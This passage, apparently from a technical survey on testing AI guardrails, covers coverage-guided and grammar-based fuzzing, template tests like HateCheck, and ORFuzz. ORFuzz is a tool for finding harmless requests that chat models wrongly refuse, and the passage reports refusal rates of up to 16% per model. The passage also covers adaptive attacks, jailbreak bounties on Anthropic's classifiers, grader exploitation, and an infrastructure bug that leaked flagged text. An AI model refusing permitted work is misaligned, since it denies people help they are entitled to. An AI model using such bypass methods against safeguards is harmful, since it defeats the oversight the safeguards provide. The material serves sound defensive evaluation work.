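RACC's results depend on the number of calibration prompts. When Wei and colleagues cut the set to 10 prompts, successful attacks raised the combined score by only 0.73%, less than rewordings did (0.96%). Ten prompts can vary along at most nine independent directions, so the method had few directions to use. With 20 prompts, the expected order (attacks above rewordings) largely returned, and with 50 or 100 the differences grew.

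In another experiment, the calibration set contained only two categories of harm, and test prompts from two other categories scored 25% lower than test prompts from those two. Wei and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. It also means that RACC will undercount tests for any kind of harm the tester forgets to include in the calibration prompts.

Because every calibration prompt is harmful, the directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, often by subject. The method doesn't look for a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of RACC's highest-scoring prompts is an ordinary question about how the assistant protects user data from hackers, though it comes from a collection of supposedly toxic prompts. A harmless text on a sensitive subject could therefore raise RACC's score, even though general instructions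 don't.

### From chat models to classifiers

Ren and colleagues' results probably carry over best to safety classifiers, because most of their experiments used models trained to classify text. BERT, with 110 million parameters, is also close in size to Meta's 86-million-parameter injection detector. But they tested small edits to ordinary sentences and left prompt injection to future work, arguing that it differs fundamentally from noise because it deliberately changes a text's meaning.

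Their method of measuring activity may also work poorly for injections. It averages each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. If a long web page contains one malicious sentence, most of the averaged tokens are harmless, which could hide the sentence's effect on the network.

Measuring coverage inside the neural network requires running the real model, so a tester can't speed up the fuzzing with a dummy. The tester also needs access to the model's internal activity, so this method can't be used on a hosted service that returns only a verdict.

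RACC is further from being usable on safety classifiers. Wei and colleagues tested it only on chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, two of which, Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023. They say it remains an open question whether the method works on much larger models. Some guardrails, such as Meta's Llama Guard, use a language model as their classifier, and RACC might transfer to those more easily than to a small dedicated detector.

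A safety classifier has to let harmless texts through as well as catch harmful ones, so a tester needs many kinds of harmless text to check for false alarms. A coverage measure designed to ignore harmless texts can't show whether the test set has enough of them. Wei and colleagues are right to want such a measure for testing whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, because harmless prompts are irrelevant to that test.

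Semantic bypasses may be even harder for RACC to detect. A chat model can answer a request that its internal activity represents as harmful. But a classifier computes its verdict from its own internal activity, so if it judges a harmful text safe, that is probably because the text looks harmless in the classifier's later layers. RACC would then credit the text with as little coverage as a harmless text such as a recipe. Measuring at earlier layers might avoid this, but Wei and colleagues did not test RACC on a classifier.

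## Grammar-based and language-model-guided fuzzers

Neuron coverage changes which inputs a fuzzer keeps, but a tester can also change how the fuzzer generates them. A grammar can supply the validly structured messages needed to test a guardrail's parsers. It is harder to generate sentences for testing the classifier, because someone must be able to say what the right verdict is for each one.

### Building a message from a grammar

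A grammar is a set of rules for building valid inputs. The one below covers a small part of JSON, a common format for requests to AI models. The arrow means "can become" and the bar means "or".

```
value  → object | list | text | number
object → { text : value }
list   → [ value , value ]
text   → "city" | "a"
number → 0 | 7
```

As *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018) explains, a generator begins with the start symbol, here `value`, and keeps replacing symbols with one of their alternatives until no symbols are left. For example:

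1. `value`
2. `object`
3. `{ text : value }`
4. `{ "city" : value }`
5. `{ "city" : list }`
6. `{ "city" : [ value , value ] }`
7. after four more replacements, `{ "city" : [ 7 , "a" ] }`

Objects and lists can contain each other endlessly, so the generator also needs a length limit. Once it reaches the limit, it picks alternatives that finish the message.

Even this tiny grammar produces a lot of messages. There are four values without any nesting: two texts and two numbers. An object combines one of the two texts with any smaller value, and a list combines any two smaller values, so the number of values with at most $d$ levels of nesting is

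$$N_d = 4 + 2N_{d-1} + N_{d-1}^2, \qquad N_0 = 4.$$

This gives 28 values for one level, 844 for two and 714,028 for three, all of them valid JSON. Random edits produce valid JSON much less often. Without its spaces, the message above has 16 characters, and 11 of the 16 possible single-character deletions make it invalid.

A program normally rejects an invalid message before the code behind the parser runs. *Building Fast Fuzzers* (2019) describes the main advantage of grammars as getting more inputs past the parser to exercise deeper logic. In a guardrail, this logic includes the code that unpacks tool calls and decodes text before the classifier reads it. A fuzzer guided by coverage feedback can also reach this code, but it has to discover the format along the way.

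Generating inputs from a grammar is also fast because the generator doesn't need to run or instrument the program under test. *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) cites two fuzzers, F1 and F0, that can produce millions of valid inputs per second.

Some inputs need more than valid structure. For example, a guardrail might require each tool result to include the ID of an earlier tool call, and simple replacement rules like those above can't make two distant parts of a message match. Testers can add constraints to the grammar to enforce the match, but this slows fuzzing somewhat.

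A grammar also leaves out whatever its author considered impossible. IBM's validator for JSON-RPC messages crashed on the number zero, which is valid JSON but not a valid JSON-RPC message. The grammar above produces `0` in two replacements, but a grammar that described only valid JSON-RPC messages would never produce it. A tester with a precise grammar therefore still needs some inputs that violate it.

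### Generators written by coding agents

The oldest objection to this method is that someone has to write the grammar. Coding agents (language models that can read source code and run commands) now do this cheaply. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) gave an agent the source code of seven Java libraries, including the JSON parser Gson, and had it write an input generator for each. Each generator cost $7.54 to $12.84 on average, depending on how much extra guidance the agent received.

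On four of the seven libraries, including Gson, at least one version of the agent's generator covered significantly more branches than a human-written one. On a library that reads compiled Java files, the agent's generator covered 54% less. The human author had used the library's own functions to build valid files, while the agent wrote the bytes directly and often got them wrong.

The study also ran every generator with and without coverage guidance. With the human-written generators, guidance increased branch coverage on all seven libraries, by 40% on average. With the agent's generators, the average change was between −0.1% and +2.0% and was never statistically significant. A small benefit could easily go undetected with five repetitions per library, but it would hardly matter.

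For one of the libraries, which decompresses files, the human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to discover the file format by following coverage. Coverage guidance increased the number of branches the fuzzer reached by 229%. The agent's generator wrote a valid header and valid tables every time, which left little for coverage guidance to add.

A guardrail's message format is usually documented, so an agent could probably write a good generator for it too. Coverage guidance would then matter less even for the parsers, where the case for it is strongest. However, Vikram measured branches covered rather than bugs found, and a coverage report would still help find code that the generator never reaches.

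### Templates that carry their labels

Researchers who test classifiers use a similar method with sentences. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. One of its templates for testing sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Given two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"), the tool generates all $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ possible sentences.

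A template is in effect a very small grammar with a label attached. All 12 sentences are negative because the author wrote the template and chose the words to make them so. The test therefore has an oracle that doesn't depend on a second program or a judging model. Google's commercial sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of a larger set of such sentences.

CheckList also includes metamorphic tests. Some change a detail that shouldn't affect the score, such as the name of a city. Others make a change that should affect the score only in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline shouldn't make its sentiment score more positive. In one set of tests that added negative phrases like this, Google's score rose noticeably 34.6% of the time.

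In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech, which brings it close to safety classification. They interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate, reviewed earlier research, and used both to choose 29 behaviours to test. They tested 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a hateful sentence.

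Röttger and colleagues produced 3,901 test cases, most of them from 460 templates, and had five annotators judge each one. For 99.4% of cases, at least four annotators agreed with the intended label. The kappa score for agreement between annotators was 0.93, compared with 0.55 in the study of borderline prompts discussed earlier. They then removed the disputed cases and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

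The table shows how often two commercial services gave the correct verdict, around the end of 2020.

| Test cases | Correct verdict | Google's Perspective | Two Hat's SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All hateful cases | Hateful | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | Harmless | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Hateful statements made harmless by a negation | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
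| Neutral statements that mention a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100.0% |

Perspective caught most of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones, including nearly all the negated statements. SiftNinja did well on harmless cases mainly because it rarely flagged anything. It would have done well on a metamorphic test too, but the labelled cases show that it missed 91% of the hateful ones.

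When used as classifiers in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), language models still had more trouble with statements that oppose hate speech than with anything else HateCheck tests. Giving the models a definition of hate speech made them miss fewer hateful texts, but it also tended to make Llama 3 raise more false alarms.

### What the template's author did not foresee

Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. If nobody thought of a weakness, no template tests for it, and filling in the existing templates in more ways doesn't help find it.

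HateCheck's labels are so reliable partly because it leaves out the hard cases. It excludes humour, for example, because interviewees and earlier research didn't agree on when a joke is hateful. A classifier could therefore pass all 29 tests and still handle jokes badly.

Templates also don't carry over automatically to new settings. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but drops those for reclaimed slurs (insults that a group has adopted for itself) and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A developer with a prompt-injection detector would need an entirely new set of behaviours to test.

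A systematic list helps people think of more tests. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The team behind one commercial sentiment model also used CheckList to find new bugs in the model, which they had already tested extensively.

CheckList can also use a language model to suggest words for a gap in a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions were "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". "Regret" reverses the sentence's label, so the user has to sort the suggestions before using them. This problem is much bigger when a language model writes the whole sentence.

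### Language models as helpers in software fuzzing

In ordinary software fuzzing, a language model can write the harness or alter the inputs without changing the rest of the method. The fuzzer still runs a program, and a crash or sanitizer report shows a fault.

Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in 2023. By late 2024, it had used them to add more than 370,000 lines of code coverage across 272 C and C++ projects and had found 26 new vulnerabilities. The projects had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of the vulnerabilities, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found it.

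Only some of this came from reaching new code. In the JSON library cJSON, the new harness found a vulnerability that a human-written harness had missed, although both tested the same function.

The code for this system is public, and Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation* lists most of the bugs the system has found. All but two of the listed bugs are memory errors. One of the other two is a denial-of-service flaw involving regular expressions, the same general kind of problem Red Hat found in its own detector.

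A bad harness can produce convincing false reports. FuzzingBrain's *Audit at a Glance* describes crashes with a sanitizer trace and a plausible list of function calls that no real caller could cause. Maintainers then have to work out which reports describe real bugs. A bad harness could also hide a real bug, such as LiteLLM's mismatched label.

Using language models to alter inputs directly has been less successful. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) connected four open reasoning models to AFL++. The fuzzer sent an input to the model, which analysed its format and returned an altered version. The fuzzer continued its usual random edits while it waited.

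No model consistently beat plain AFL++. After four hours, the combined system using Llama 3.3 and the best of three prompts covered more branches than AFL++ on only 5 of the 26 test programs listed. On the database SQLite, it covered 26.9% of branches, compared with 63.3% for AFL++. About 35% of the queries to Llama 3.3 timed out, and AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs per second, so the model could contribute only a small share of the inputs.

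Some of these numbers probably reflect faults in the setup. On a JSON library, two of the prompts led to about 24% coverage after one hour but only 0.42% in the four-hour runs, and a longer run shouldn't cover so much less. The models are also far behind those of 2026. The study is therefore weak evidence about what language models can do, but the difference in speed is still a good reason to have a model write one fast generator instead of thousands of individual inputs.

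### Fuzzers and code-reading agents in 2026

Language models can also look for bugs without a fuzzer. According to the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), these models became essential for vulnerability research in early 2026. A year earlier, most vulnerability reports that open-source projects received from language models were worthless.

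*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) provides the clearest comparison so far, between two systems that Google regularly runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep is an agent that reads new code changes once a day and writes test cases for any bugs it finds.

Between April and September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, counting only reports that led to a fix and were not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. Before this filtering, Fuzzilli had 178 reports and BigSleep had 95, which is another example of how a raw count of failing inputs can mislead.

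Only 25% of the specific bugs overlapped. This probably understates how many bugs both systems could have found, because developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other finds it. In separate experiments, Groß estimated the overlap at around 60%. By either estimate, each system found many vulnerabilities that the other couldn't, and Groß recommends using both.

Fuzzing is also still more reliable than agents that only read code. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says these agents often report bugs that don't exist, while OSS-Fuzz has a false positive rate near zero. Google now passes crashes from OSS-Fuzz to an agent that finds the cause and writes a patch. This works well because each report includes an input that makes the program fail, which the agent can rerun to check its patch. A classifier's wrong verdict doesn't come with similar proof that it is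 wrong.

### ORFuzz and the search for false alarms

Language models can also write test prompts for another AI model, with a judging model to score the results. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find harmless requests that chat models refuse. A typical example would be a request to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program. An unjustified refusal is the same kind of error as a false alarm, although it comes from the chat model itself rather than a separate guardrail.

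Twenty volunteers first rated 2,500 pairs, each made up of a request and a reply from one of five chat models. They said whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused it. A request counted as a false alarm if most of them considered it harmless and most said the model had refused it.

Zhang and colleagues then used these ratings to train OR-Judge, two judging models based on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The first estimates the probability $p_h$ that a request is harmful, and the second estimates the probability that the reply answers the request. The system also prompts the chat model under test to state whether it refused for safety reasons. It combines that statement with the second judge's estimate to calculate $p_r$, the probability that the model refused because of safety concerns.

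ORFuzz repeats the following steps:

1. Choose three seeds from a collection of known false alarms, which the system has sorted into eight categories such as cybersecurity and mental health.
2. Choose a type of rewriting. A language model might shorten the request, move it to another setting, or replace a neutral word with an alarming one.
3. Have a reasoning model produce variations of the rewriting instructions, and apply each version to each seed. With three versions and three seeds, this gives nine new requests.
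4. Send the new requests to the chat model and score its replies with OR-Judge.
5. Add new requests to the seed collection, and use the scores to choose the next seeds, types of rewriting and instructions.

The score, or reward, for each request is

$$\text{reward} = \frac{p_r - p_h + 1}{2}.$$

It is close to 1 when the request seems harmless and the model refused it for safety reasons. The table gives four made-up examples.

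| Request and reply | $p_h$ | $p_r$ | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless request, answered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Harmful request, refused | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Harmless request, refused | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Harmful request that the judge takes for harmless, refused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

To choose seeds and types of rewriting, ORFuzz balances past success against the need to try other options. If an option has earned a total reward $R$ over $n$ tries, and the system has made $t$ tries altogether, its priority is

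$$\frac{R}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}.$$

Suppose $t = 20$. A category with a total reward of 6 after ten tries has a priority of $0.60 + 0.77 = 1.37$. A category with a total reward of 0.8 after two tries has a lower average but a higher priority, $0.40 + 1.73 = 2.13$, so the system tries it next.

This loop is called "fuzzing" because it has seeds, random variation and feedback, but it doesn't measure code coverage. Zhang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how many of the eight categories the test prompts include. The judge's score replaces code coverage as the feedback and also serves as the oracle. Unlike a branch record, the score can distinguish a near miss from a complete miss, so the search can improve on a request that the model almost refused. Similar tools use the same kind of loop to find harmful requests that a model answers.

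### How much the search found

Zhang and colleagues used each method to generate 450 requests for each of the five chat models, or 2,250 per method. They used OR-Judge to determine which ones were false alarms.

| Method | False alarms | Share of 2,250 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ORFuzz | 157 | 6.98% |
| ORFuzz with random seed choice | 98 | 4.36% |
| ORFuzz with fixed rewriting instructions | 71 | 3.16% |
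| Rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones | 43 | 1.91% |
| An earlier language-model fuzzer, adapted to this task | 13 | 0.58% |
| Asking a language model for examples | 9 | 0.40% |

ORFuzz found more than three times as many false alarms as the best competing method. Some of this advantage probably comes from its seeds, since it started from requests that chat models were known to refuse, while the fourth-place method started from harmful prompts. Results from weaker versions of ORFuzz suggest that choosing seeds and improving the instructions also help, although such results can vary between runs.

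The results for the chat models ranged from 1.3% for Phi 3.5 to 16.0% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 was more likely to refuse harmless requests that touched on crime, while Gemma 2 was more likely to refuse those about physical and mental health.

Simple templates triggered wrong refusals at an even higher rate. For the user study, the researchers had combined harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a sentence, with sentences that mentioned something harmful. Volunteers judged that the five chat models wrongly refused between 27% and 87% of these requests. But there were only four templates, so the requests kept exposing the same few weaknesses, whereas ORFuzz's requests covered all eight categories for every model.

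ORFuzz also published a collection of 1,855 of its requests that had caused false alarms in at least three of the five chat models. On a group of ten models, the average false alarm rate for this collection was 63.56%. That figure partly reflects how the requests were selected, because the ten models include the original five. Every request had already caused false alarms in at least three of those five, so their average would be at least 60% if they responded the same way again. Even if the original five had refused every request, the five new models would still have averaged 27%, so many of the requests also cause false alarms in models that weren't used to select them.

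### When the judge is wrong

All of these results except the volunteers' ratings depend on OR-Judge. Its judgements matched people's much better than those of other language models did. Its F1 score for recognising harmful requests was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o, the next best.

The score of 0.86 may be too high. Each request in the user study appeared in five pairs, one for each chat model, and the researchers describe splitting the pairs at random into training and test data. If they did, nearly every request in the test data also appeared in the training data with another model's reply. OR-Judge would then have been tested on requests whose correct label it had already learned, and it might do worse on the new requests that ORFuzz generates.

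A search like this also selects for the judge's mistakes. In the last row of the reward table, the chat model correctly refuses a harmful request, but the judge labels the request harmless. The reward is 0.90, higher than for the genuine false alarm in the row above. ORFuzz would keep building on that request and give more weight to the type of rewriting that produced it. The judge can therefore be wrong much more often on the reported false alarms than on ordinary requests.

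OR-Judge both guided ORFuzz's search and counted the results, so some of the 157 false alarms may be requests that OR-Judge misclassified. This also affects the comparison between methods. The adapted fuzzer used the same judge for guidance, but the methods that didn't search could not select for its mistakes.

Mistakes about whether a request is harmful are likely to be common here because rewriting often changes what the request means. Zhang and colleagues give one example that keeps the meaning, changing "end the Python process" to "kill the Python process", and another that changes it slightly, turning a request about making a cup into one about making "a dangerous cup". After several rounds of rewriting, a harmless request can become one that a model should refuse.

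Unlike a metamorphic test, ORFuzz can handle such changes because OR-Judge scores each new request separately. A request that has become harmful doesn't distort the results as long as OR-Judge identifies it as harmful.

OR-Bench, an earlier collection, contains prompts that a language model rewrote from harmful ones and that are labeled harmless. The 20 volunteers rated a sample and considered about half of it harmful. A chat model is arguably right to refuse those prompts, but a test based on OR-Bench's labels would count each refusal as a false alarm.

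The volunteers often disagreed with each other as well, with a kappa of 0.55. They split evenly on a request for help making a convincing copy of a university degree as a stage prop. OR-Judge was trained on the share of volunteers who considered each request harmful, so it can give a request like this a score near 0.5. A tester can then set a stricter threshold and count only requests that nearly everyone would consider harmless.

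People's ratings shaped OR-Judge, but it alone scored the 1,855 requests in the final collection. The volunteers spent an average of eight hours on the survey, or about 12 seconds per pair if each rated all 2,500. At that speed, one person could check the whole collection by hand in a little over six hours.

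## Adaptive attacks and what a run without findings shows

A coverage-guided fuzzer searches for inputs that make a program do something new, whereas an adaptive attack searches for inputs that a guardrail gets wrong. The attacker designs the search with knowledge of the guardrail and uses its verdict on each text to decide what to send next.

Let $h(x) = 1$ mean that a text $x$ is harmful, and let $v(x)$ be the guardrail's verdict. An attacker who wants a semantic bypass is looking for a text with

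$$h(x) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v(x) = \text{safe}.$$

Neither condition involves coverage. After six inputs, a fuzzer has covered all ten branch outcomes in the toy guardrail, but an attacker can keep searching for inputs that get past it. If the guardrail returns a score, the attacker can also see which failed attempts came close and build on those, as ORFuzz did in its search for false alarms.

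A guardrail that stops every known attack may still fail against someone who has studied it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically develop new attacks on defences that used to work.

### What an adaptive evaluation has to state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, includes a checklist of errors that can invalidate a claim of robustness. It recommends defining the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in a precise threat model, and assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The attack should also run against the full defence. For a guardrail, this includes the parsing, the rules and the action taken, so testing the classifier alone isn't enough.

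One of the attacker's capabilities is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. A vendor could truthfully report any of these as the attack success rate of the same guardrail, so the rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each one and some requests may never succeed. A tester therefore has to measure the rate for each number of attempts instead of calculating it from $p$.

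An evaluation must also define what counts as a successful attack. It could be a "safe" verdict from the guardrail, or a detailed harmful answer from the model behind it, which is harder to get. The evaluation must report the false-alarm rate too, because a guardrail that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero. The checklist covers this with an item on accuracy when nobody is attacking.

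Several items on the checklist test the attack itself. An adaptive attack should do better than any other kind, and an attack should eventually succeed every time as the tester lifts the limits on it. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and its failures are not evidence that the defence works. Even a good attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If it succeeds on 30% of test cases, the guardrail withstands at most 70%, and a better attack could lower that figure.

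### Anthropic's first bounty

Some of the most detailed published evaluations come from Anthropic, which tested its own defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence, which consists of two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The aim was to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

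Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's architecture. The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the model to answer the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. A language model graded the answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an average answer from a model without safeguards. Most participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

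None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on these attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with the hours participants said they had spent.

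The grading was a weak point. Sharma and colleagues believe the most successful participants mainly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. ORFuzz's search had the same problem with its judge.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would make it unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but Sharma and colleagues tested that version only with automated attacks. It refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Its constitution was also different and covered only chemical weapons. The paper's abstract gives the hours of human testing and the small increase in refusals close together, so a reader could easily assume that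 both describe the same system.

The attack success rates need similar care. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the participants' prompts against several configurations.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

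Most of these prompts failed even against a model with no safeguards, probably because participants had changed the questions' meaning while trying to get past the classifiers. The 0.5% is therefore best read as a large reduction from 14%, not as the chance that a well-made attack succeeds.

The software developer Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because a strategy that works on some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this standard because they were concerned about non-experts, who would need reliable answers at every step of a long process. If each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. The right standard depends on the threat. A single successful prompt injection may be enough to make an AI agent leak a password, so a test of an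 injection detector needs to count even one bypass as a failure.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the code around the classifier. After the output classifier flagged a reply, the system could still send up to 128 more tokens to the user. The classifier had flagged the reply correctly, so a test of its verdicts alone would have missed the bug. A test could catch it by checking the invariant that no text reaches the user after the classifier has flagged the reply.

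### Four versions compared

Cunningham and colleagues describe further bounties on four versions of the defence. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. The "last generation" is their own reimplementation of the two-classifier design. The exchange classifier judges each reply together with the message that prompted it. The final two versions use a first check that takes little compute to decide which conversations need a second check that takes more.

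| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the last generation did. It refuses about one request in 2,000 on average, though the rate may be higher for some users. Its first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes little computation and uses the guarded model's internal activity as input. In an earlier test, a probe of this kind flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

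The evidence that the production version is the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If that version were as weak as the last generation, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 12%, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently. If it were only as robust as the two-stage version, the chance would be 48%. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds, and the versions guarded different models.

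Nobody in the bounty found an attack on the two-stage version that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had therefore made 569,000 attempts without finding something that another group could find. The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks in its own bounty, but that result also depends on who the testers were.

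These human testers were also far slower than a fuzzer, making about 114 attempts an hour against the production version, while the fuzzer in Google's compression example made around 300,000 a second. But the number of attempts, a fuzzer's main strength, didn't determine what the testers found.

The bounties also exposed more faults outside the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks, and they recommend thorough end-to-end testing. Fuzzing could help with that testing.

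### No failures in 3,000 draws

If a fuzzer reports no findings on a guardrail, a tester can under certain conditions quantify what this shows.

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly generated input makes the guardrail fail. If the tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - p)^n$. To get an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence, we look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

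$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$, this gives $p \approx 0.1\%$. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the tester would probably have seen at least one failure. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. Meta's classifier would take a little over three days to process that many full-length texts one at a time.

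The calculation assumes that the oracle recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share $q$ of them, the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{qn}.$$

A judging model that detects half of all semantic bypasses would therefore double the limit to 0.2%. An oracle that detects only crashes has $q = 0$ for semantic bypasses, so the run gives no limit, however long it lasts.

### Behaviours seen exactly once

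A fuzzer's log records more than the number of failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input is an animal, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, is a species. If the survey keeps finding new species, many more probably remain undiscovered.

The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, makes this precise. If $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has produced, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is

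$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. If we shuffle the inputs and set the last one aside, its behaviour is missing from all the others only if it is one of those 20. Every input is equally likely to end up last, so the chance of this is 20 in a million. The next input is in nearly the same position as the one we set aside.

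Böhme tried this on a week-long AFL run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred only once, which gives an estimated chance of about 0.000007 that the next input finds a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 0.0000008, or one new path for every 1.3 million inputs. AFL's own display misleadingly made the search look as if it had sped up, because the latest new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours but only 31 seconds old after 24 hours.

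This also gives an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug, provided that the oracle detects the bug when it occurs. Inputs that trigger an undiscovered crash are a subset of the inputs that show new behaviour, so they can't be more common.

This argument fails for semantic bypasses. The toy guardrail has only six paths, and a fuzzer will soon have taken each of them at least twice. Then $f_1 = 0$, so the estimated chance of a new behaviour is zero. But one in every ten inputs could still be a semantic bypass, because a bypass takes a path already in the coverage record.

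### The fuzzer's inputs and an attacker's

Both estimates describe the inputs that the fuzzer generates. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the fuzzer generates input $x$, and let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the guardrail fails. A clean run puts a limit on

$$\mu(F) = \sum_{x \in F} \mu(x).$$

An attacker chooses inputs with different probabilities, $\nu(x)$, and $\nu(F)$ can be close to 1 even if $\mu(F)$ is tiny, because an attacker who has found one text that works can send it every time. A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable in ordinary use, but against an attacker it mainly affects how long the search takes, and a clever search may take far fewer than a million attempts.

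The fuzzer may also be unable to generate the relevant inputs. A harness with a 100-character limit, like IBM's, never produces an oversized request, so $\mu(F)$ would be zero for agentgateway's fault in handling such requests. The estimate would be correct, but the gateway would still be easy to bypass.

Böhme states that the statistical claims hold only for inputs a fuzzer can generate from its seeds and its methods of altering them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly proposes using the Good-Turing estimate as the risk that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, but only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. The people who broke Anthropic's two-stage version don't meet those conditions, so the estimate doesn't apply to them.

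A tester can bring $\mu$ closer to real use by drawing inputs from the service's own traffic. A clean run then gives a fair estimate of how often the guardrail fails for ordinary users, which is useful for measuring false alarms. Semantic bypasses are harder to assess this way, because attacks are rare in most traffic and past traffic won't contain new ones.

### How feedback biases the estimates

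The formulas also assume that the probabilities stay the same throughout the run. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, since its later inputs depend on what it found earlier. The order of the inputs therefore matters, so the shuffling argument no longer works.

In LLVM's three-character example, the chance that a guess triggers the crash rises from about one in 16.8 million at the start to one in 256 when only the last character is missing. A risk estimate made at the start would by then be too low by a factor of more than 65,000.

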